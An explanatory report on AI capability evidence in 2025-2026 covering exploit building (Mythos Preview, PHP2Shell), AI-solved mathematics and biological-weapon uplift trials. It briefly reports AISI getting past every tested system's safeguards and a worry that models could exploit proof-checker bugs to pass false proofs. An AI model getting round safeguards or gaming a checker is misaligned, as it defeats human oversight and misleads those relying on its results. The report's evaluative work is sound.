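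Stenberg's test was more realistic. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and reported four others that were not real. He saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But experts had checked curl more thoroughly than almost any other program, and its maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. If those tools had already exposed most of the flaws a model could find, even a much better model would have found little. The result counts against the strongest claims for Mythos Preview, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would do on ordinary software.

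The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks, where an agent must find and exploit a series of weaknesses to reach its goal. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts on a network called Cooling Tower, where no other model had succeeded. The institute cautioned that its networks had no active defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, though many real networks are poorly defended.

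Anthropic later ran something close to the test Rohlf had wanted in 2024. It gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the web browser Firefox, and the model built working exploits for eight of them by itself. A patch shows where the flaw was, so the model only had to work out how to exploit it. In a 2020 analysis, the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 such flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

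### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. It judged the model's ability to exploit flaws separately from its ability to find them.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests into a single score and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

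The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead is uncertain, but even the low estimate puts it ahead of schedule. Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

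The highest achievable score on a test can be well below 100%. ExploitGym, a newer and harder test, contains 898 known flaws, but its makers estimated that an attacker could fully exploit only 60% to 70% of them. Epoch AI therefore treated 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score. It found that the exact limit made little difference as long as it was at least 50%.

If the model was seven months early, as Epoch AI estimated, ordinary progress would bring other models to the same level by about the end of 2026. Defenders who dismissed the announcement as exaggerated could have been right and still had only a few more months to prepare.

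The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret because no public test was difficult enough to distinguish between the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded. In April the count was about 2.4 times its 2025 level, and in May it was about 3.6 times that level.

That rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a large increase in spending on the search for flaws. An organisation that spent 3.6 times as much on searching might have seen most of the increase even with an older model. Separating the two effects would require running an older model on the same code with the same budget, and Epoch AI had no such comparison.

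Members of Project Glasswing were enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, though the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the best models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. That claim also covered OpenAI's models, so it does not show that Mythos Preview was better than its rivals.

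Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, and that earlier models had already been very good at finding flaws. Its main advantages in finding them were probably that it reported fewer imaginary ones and judged better which ones were serious. A model that can build a working exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves people a lot of checking. Between July and October 2026, the security team for PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

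### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The worst flaw in PHP itself shows why the ability to build exploits matters. A developer saw the first signs of it in 2024 while fixing another problem. Nobody could find a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team could not agree on a fix, and work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure".

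On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack that could take over a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), Calif had been working with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. People had already known about the weakness for two years, and AI helped to show that attackers could use it. Like the companies that kept using MD5, PHP's developers had taken the lack of a known attack as a sign that they had time.

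The repair changed about 200 files. A small group kept it secret for about ten weeks while large web-hosting companies prepared, and planned to publish it on 21 October. The day before, reference numbers for two critical flaws began circulating online. Pearlman reports that the first leaks listed a severity of 10 out of 10, but the official score was 9.2. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and another company released repaired software early.

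Organizations responded immediately to the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. Government websites in Germany and Finland and some European hospital and school sites went offline while staff installed the patch, according to an Atlantic article that Heer (2026) quotes in *A.I. Has Made It Easy to Brute Force the Internet*. Japanese banks and airlines also took services offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

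Within a day, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cybersecurity agency, said the flaws were harder to exploit than expected and that his agency had planned for much faster attackers. Dozens of experts interviewed for *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) said that no attempt had succeeded and that most of the published attack programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

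Some companies announced break-ins too soon. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the report. Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws, but said on 25 October that it could not confirm the link. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation by the afternoon of 26 October, though a victim might not have noticed or reported an attack.

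Attacks had worked on decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract hackers. One researcher recorded 35 successes on machines he had deliberately made easy to attack. By 28 October, the company GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts on its decoys and only two successes, both by the same attacker (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). The success rate, about one in 100,000, was so low mostly because the attackers' programs were bad. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had an attack that worked on normally configured servers, but it kept the attack private.

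### Was it an overreaction?

By December people in the industry were asking whether the response had been excessive. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, put the choice as "real emergency or mass hysteria". Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, described a conference held the week before the PHP news, where many people had predicted that AI would make the internet severely hostile within six to 12 months. He also quoted a former OpenAI researcher who compared the moment to 1 March 2020, just before the Covid lockdowns. Mowshowitz recommended modest precautions and told his readers not to panic. The 12 months end in October 2027, so it is too early to judge the prediction.

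The security journalist Zack Whittaker admitted that he had expected a wave of attacks. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, Whittaker (2026) credited its absence to the weeks of secret preparation and to luck, because the flaws were so hard to exploit. Adrian Sanabria, a security commentator, also wrote that "we lucked out", and added "so far". He hoped that the publicity had helped security staff get the support they needed to patch.

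Two weeks without reports of widespread attacks could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the precautions worked. The unpatched servers help distinguish these explanations. On 22 October the company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on vulnerable versions and about one million on repaired ones. Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that nearly 30 million servers were still out of date two weeks after the patches came out. If fast patching had been the main protection, attackers should have broken into large numbers of these machines, but nobody had reported this by late October. The difficulty of the attack probably mattered more, though patching still protected many important sites because the largest hosting companies had received the repair first.

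The emergency patching was sensible, even though the fears of immediate mass attacks were too pessimistic. On 21 October administrators knew that a working attack existed and that details were leaking. They could not know how soon criminals would have one, and researchers at one start-up said they had built their own in less than a day. Installing a patch is far less disruptive than losing control of a server. It is harder to say whether banks and airlines should have gone offline, because that depends on how long they needed to install the patch and how much harm the interruption did.

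On 19 November PHP's developers released patches for seven more critical flaws. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of them existed because the October fix was incomplete. Even administrators who had patched immediately in October therefore had to patch again.

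## Language models and mathematics, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems in mathematics, but it had only found solutions that people had already published. As with GPT-4 and hacking, the critics were right about the evidence, but models soon gained the ability. A newer model solved a minor open problem about eleven weeks after the announcement, and by the end of November 2026 AI had settled some of the most famous questions in mathematics.

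### Gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for the world's best school-age mathematicians, who write their proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Both models solved the same five problems.

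Many mathematicians were unimpressed. One wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* that they were "still not worried", partly because such models often produce many answers and submit the one they rate highest. A team of students who worked separately and handed in only their best solution would also score better than a single student. Gregor Dolinar, the contest's president, said the organisers could not validate the companies' methods or how much computing they had used. Gary Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called the results impressive but found it hard to tell how much they mattered, since neither company had explained much about its system.

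Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) made the most precise objection. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. A model that had improved a little and one that had improved a lot would probably both have scored five out of six, so the score could hardly distinguish the two.

The models' methods had changed more than their score since 2024. That year, DeepMind's specialised systems solved four of the six problems, according to the announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 both companies' models wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, without tools or internet access. OpenAI said that its model relied on general-purpose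 techniques and was not built for the Olympiad (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*).

### The ten "solved" problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. Some are deep, while others are minor puzzles that hardly anyone has tried. Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and marks each one as open or solved.

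eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts how the October claim grew as people repeated it. The mathematician Mark Sellke posted about GPT-5's work on ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", and GPT-5 had found existing papers with the solutions.

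Rivals publicly criticized the mistake. Ha (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘embarrassing’ math*, quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that OpenAI's researchers were "hoisted by their own GPTards". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote, "this is embarrassing." Weil deleted his post, and other OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs.

In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2025) took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to super-intelligent machines was "ever fuzzier". She wrote that the model had copied answers from the internet and presented them as its own. By Bloom's account, however, GPT-5 had found references, and Weil had presented them as new solutions. The episode was good evidence of carelessness at OpenAI, but little evidence of how soon a model would solve an open problem.

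The episode did show that GPT-5 was useful for searching the literature. The model had found ten solutions unknown to the person who kept the list of Erdős problems. Erdős alone wrote more than a thousand papers, and a keyword search can easily miss a result stated in different terms. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the mathematician Terence Tao was among those who concluded that AI could be useful.

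### The first real solutions

The same mistake happened again at Christmas. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 on batches of Erdős problems. The model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problems as easier than they were. On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977.

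By 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier solution, and a separate AI tool confirmed the logic of the proof.

That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. It had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so it was still sensible to doubt any new announcement until someone had searched the literature. The success rate was also low. In May another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

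### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had achieved a major result by disproving a conjecture of Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points the count can grow only slightly faster than the number of points, and most mathematicians believed him. The model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

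OpenAI published the proof with comments from nine leading mathematicians who had checked it. Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the Annals of Mathematics, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof came close. The model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Other mathematicians improved on the result within weeks, and a group that included Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved dozens of Erdős problems, stopped working on them.

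### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns formulas that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Their Jacobian determinant measures how much they stretch or shrink space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the formulas can be undone over a small enough region. The conjecture was that they can then be undone everywhere, so that two different inputs never give the same output.

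By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample with three inputs, which Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, sets out in full:

- First output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- Third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a student can confirm with calculus. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, the third output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Because different inputs give the same output, the conjecture is false for three or more variables, though it is still open for two.

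The example was easy to check, but Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it. He pointed out that 1,329 coefficients in the determinant all have to cancel, while each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. According to the June 2026 subtitle of *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026), new results "challenge AI's promise" in this area. On 3 September Tao (2026) wrote that a mainly AI-generated solution was "increasingly realistic", and worried that it might spoil the problem as a source of new ideas. Five days later OpenAI announced its solution, which showed that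 a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it.

On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a stronger result with no outside force. They had used AI heavily to produce it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they followed a route experts had expected to work. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

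### Permanents and determinants

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, each has about 2.4 billion billion terms, but Gaussian elimination gives the determinant in a few thousand multiplications. The minus signs make this shortcut possible, and nobody had found a comparable one for the permanent. The new proofs show that none exists using only additions and multiplications, because the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

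Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). VP versus VNP is a simpler relative of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Fortnow thought P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine", because the new technique cannot handle everything an ordinary computer can do. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he told readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

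Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, was less sure about the date, writing "Who the hell knows?" But the proof raised his confidence that P and NP differ by only one percentage point, from 95% to 96%. This moves the odds from 19:1 to 24:1, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Fortnow has named the missing step, which is a good reason for doubt, though similar forecasts had done poorly in the preceding year.

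### The Riemann hypothesis and the proof checkers

On 20 November, the day of the Navier–Stokes result, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers had passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

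Outsiders could still judge it within hours. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, sensibly warned that afternoon that a claimed proof is not yet an accepted one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that by early evening, Universal Time, an independently written checker had accepted the whole proof after running for 28 minutes. The next day the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics declared "full confidence" in it (Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). They had confirmed four things:

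- The library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted, means what mathematicians mean by it.
- The code runs without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
- Several separately written checkers accept every step.

People need to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because a computer can confirm a flawless proof of the wrong one. In October OpenAI released 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, warned that nobody had yet tested much of this code systematically. According to a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code did not state the paper's main theorem in about 38 cases. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Authors had also withdrawn three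 of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

Proof checkers can have bugs too, and AI models found several in 2026. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen a model try this without being asked, but had just built a checker mathematically proven never to accept a false proof. The volunteers used this checker on the Riemann proof.

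Each step in a formal proof either follows the rules or doesn't, and anyone can run the check again. Formal proofs therefore avoid the experimenter's regress, which helped defenders of cold fusion dismiss failed experiments. Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. After the October release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years on a conjecture that one of the proofs settled, and she found the paper presenting it impossible to read without AI help.

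### What the evidence of 2025 supported

Epoch AI's judgement of the Olympiad has held up well because it was about how much one score could show and left open what AI would do next. Olson treated one bad announcement as evidence of where progress was heading, and her judgement has not held up well. The writer in Scientific American was right that choosing the best of many attempts makes a comparison with students unfair. But the same practice is a strength in research, because a mathematician needs only one correct proof and a checker can pick it out. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one proof (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

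OpenAI's researchers had pointed to a trend as well as the medal. In an announcement reprinted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, they estimated that successive sets of test problems take the best people about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes. Three more tenfold increases would reach problems that take about ten months of full-time work. Extending the trend that far risked the first-step fallacy, because contest problems have known solutions and use familiar methods. But the trend rested on several measurements, and the 2025 models already worked without the hand translation and extra days that the earlier system had needed.

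In October 2025, this evidence was reason to expect AI to solve minor open problems fairly soon, but not to be confident that the Riemann hypothesis would be settled within 13 months. Buzzard, who had spent years promoting computer-checked mathematics, admitted in his introduction to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, that in 2024 he would probably not have believed how mathematicians would be working two years later. By contrast, Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and does mathematics in his spare time, took six months' leave in 2024 to finish his projects while he was still better at mathematics than AI.

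By late 2026 the companies' record had changed how experts received their claims. Aaronson wrote in *Every call* (2026) that he had to take even rumours of breakthroughs seriously because so many earlier ones had proved correct.

### Who deserves the credit

People can still dispute who had the ideas behind a proof after it has been checked. The day before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster had released AI-assisted proofs of blowup for several related equations, also with an outside force. Tao (2026) noted that "external events" had made them publish far earlier than planned. Their method came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. It adds finer and finer ripples to a flow, with each layer amplifying the next. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *After Math* that OpenAI's announcement started a debate about credit and how much people and machines had each contributed.

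The debate affects what the result shows about AI, but not whether the theorem is true. If OpenAI's system started from an idea that people supplied, the September proof is evidence that AI can carry out a very difficult plan, and weaker evidence that it can devise one. The unit distance counterexample is better evidence of originality, because the model used tools that nobody had successfully applied to that problem before.

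## AI models and biological and chemical weapons, 2022 to 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether AI models make biological and chemical weapons easier to build. Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, so researchers use substitutes such as written exams, mock attack plans and laboratory exercises with harmless materials.

### Forty thousand molecules

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported an experiment with a program they used to design drugs. The program normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic, but the team made it look for such molecules instead. Within six hours it listed about 40,000 candidates. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the program predicted to be even more toxic.

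Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) points out, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design program, but not whether the new molecules were toxic. It also did not show whether a chemist could make, store or spread them. The known weapons on the list suggest that the program was searching in the right area, but a chemist could already have looked those up.

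A search that keeps only the highest-scoring molecules also keeps those the program mistakenly scored too high. Suppose a program examines a million molecules, of which 1,000 are as toxic as a chemical weapon. If it correctly picks out 90% of those and wrongly picks out 4% of the rest, it will list 900 dangerous molecules and 39,960 others, so only about 2% of the molecules on the list will be that toxic.

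The length of the list is therefore a poor measure of the danger, and an attacker doesn't need a new molecule anyway. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent that chemists had known about for decades. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), whose title means "the day AI gives birth to biological weapons", still puts the 40,000 molecules in its subtitle, although it adds that many scientists think existing precautions are enough.

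### The uplift studies of 2024

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. RAND, an American research organisation, published one in January 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 15 teams of three to play attackers and write a plan within seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member. In the main experiment, each of four scenarios had one team with only the internet and two teams that also had a language model. The other three teams had different backgrounds and also used a model.

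Eight experts scored the biology and the practical side of each plan from 1 to 9. The researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan that scored 9 on one and 1 on the other got 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5. The plans written with a model were not significantly better, meaning chance could easily explain the difference.

RAND's study was only weak evidence that language models do not help people plan biological attacks. Only four teams worked without a model, and Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. The models dated from summer 2023, and the study did not measure how far they fell short of being useful. RAND nevertheless announced that language models do not increase the risk of biological attacks. Walsh (2024) objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this might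 overstate the results, because the study had looked only at planning.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, reported a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. The biologists in that half had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders who did not know who had used the model marked the written answers out of 10. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

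OpenAI acknowledged that, with about 25 people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. GPT-4 also had no web browser or other tools. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift", but was unsure how large a gain would matter in practice.

### The tests that models passed

By 2025 models were doing much better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio helped to create, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question requires picking out every correct statement from a list of at least four, so a guesser has at best a 1 in 16 chance of getting it right. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities.

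The test measures knowledge and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which an AI developer gives its own model's results, warns that a score on the test does not measure the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models help people with such questions. They gave eight sets of biology tasks to 57 novices, who had little or no experience of complex experiments, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not making full use of them.

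The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect when it asked people without scientific training to write instructions for a virology procedure. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for people with a model as for people with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. AISI had checked some AI-written instructions in a laboratory to make sure its scoring was realistic.

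### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3 safeguards. They include filters that block dangerous requests and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) says the company could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a weapon. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's own trials, in which people who used a model wrote better plans for acquiring biological weapons. Such trials, called uplift studies, were small, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier ones had as few as eight to ten participants.

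That July OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use other tools, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking precautions anyway.

Both companies acted without waiting for proof that their models were dangerous, because they could not rule it out. This was reasonable, since the possible harm was enormous and the safeguards affected only a small share of users. But the safeguards mainly delay misuse. AISI got around the safeguards of every system it tested, though this took its experts more than seven hours on one model, compared with ten minutes on a model released six months earlier. Safeguards are also easy to remove from models that anyone can download, and AISI estimated that these models were four to eight months behind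 the best ones.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Good written instructions do not guarantee that a person can carry them out in a laboratory. The few studies that had tested whether AI helped people do laboratory work were tiny. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, was a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience used either the internet alone or the internet and one of OpenAI's models.

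The non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks. Three of the tasks covered the core skills needed to build a virus, practised on harmless material. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

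Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks taken separately, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without.

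People with models also got further through the procedures and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than the same result on 22 separate tests would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

### What the result can exclude

In a null result, the difference between groups could easily be due to chance. How much it rules out depends on how many people succeeded, and here only nine did. If the models made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group. If the models doubled the odds of success, about six of the nine should have come from the group that had them.

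| Effect of having a model | Share of successes expected with a model | Chance that exactly four of nine had one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 25% |
| Odds of success doubled | 2/3 | 10% |
| Odds of success tripled | 3/4 | 4% |

The result was therefore about 2.4 times as likely if the models had no effect as it was if they doubled the odds of success, and 6.3 times as likely as it was if they tripled them. Someone who initially considered no effect and a doubling equally likely should have become about 71% confident that there was no effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* (2026) likewise notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the outcome.

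Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task rose by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large gain unlikely but does not rule out one that would worry a government.

The trial also measured how well the participants used the models. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before it began. Some of those given models hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded a photograph to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with models came to think AI was helping them less, while people without them became more confident that it would have helped.

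Participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells, so more practice with AI might not have changed the result. But AISI reports that in its own laboratory studies, novices who consulted a model more were more likely to succeed. It has not published enough detail to explain the difference. More motivated novices may have both asked more questions and succeeded more often.

### Is practical skill the bottleneck?

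The trial and the written tests are consistent if the hard part of laboratory work is practical skill that nobody can learn from text. A model could then outscore most virologists on an exam and still be little use to a beginner in the laboratory. The failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks offers some support for this explanation. The cult had money and trained scientists, but RAND attributes the failure to its poor understanding of the bacterium it was using. However, that failure involved a lack of knowledge as well as of manual skill, and models are good at providing knowledge.

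In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills as different as routine techniques, which take days or weeks to learn, and the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They point to the thousands of students, including teenagers, who learn basic laboratory skills every year. But most of those students have teachers, and only nine of Active Site's 153 novices, who had none, completed the core tasks. The trial does support Jia and colleagues on one point, because more than half of the participants with only the internet managed to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor.

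*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) provides the best evidence that skill was not the whole problem. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on a task that began with a planning step, which people could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with models as getting this step right, and only 12 of them (21%) went on to complete the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, so the success rate among those people was 41%.

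The models had often given wrong advice, which may explain why people with models did no better on this task than people without them. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because those who found a workable plan may also have been more careful workers. Even so, bad advice clearly caused some of the failures, and a better model could prevent those.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This supports the view that each null result comes from a model that newer ones have already surpassed. RAND tested models from 2023, OpenAI tested GPT-4, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended.

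People can blame old models for any null result, much as supporters of cold fusion could always blame a failed experiment on the palladium. The argument is better supported here, because researchers have identified specific errors and shown that newer models avoid them. But no published trial has shown that novices who get the better advice then succeed in the laboratory. Similarly, people who think practical skill is the bottleneck can always say that a successful exercise left out some harder skill. Active Site's trial did leave out getting the materials and setting up a laboratory, and it didn't require participants to combine the separate tasks.

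### Anthropic's position in late 2026

Anthropic now distinguishes two levels of danger. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Around September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

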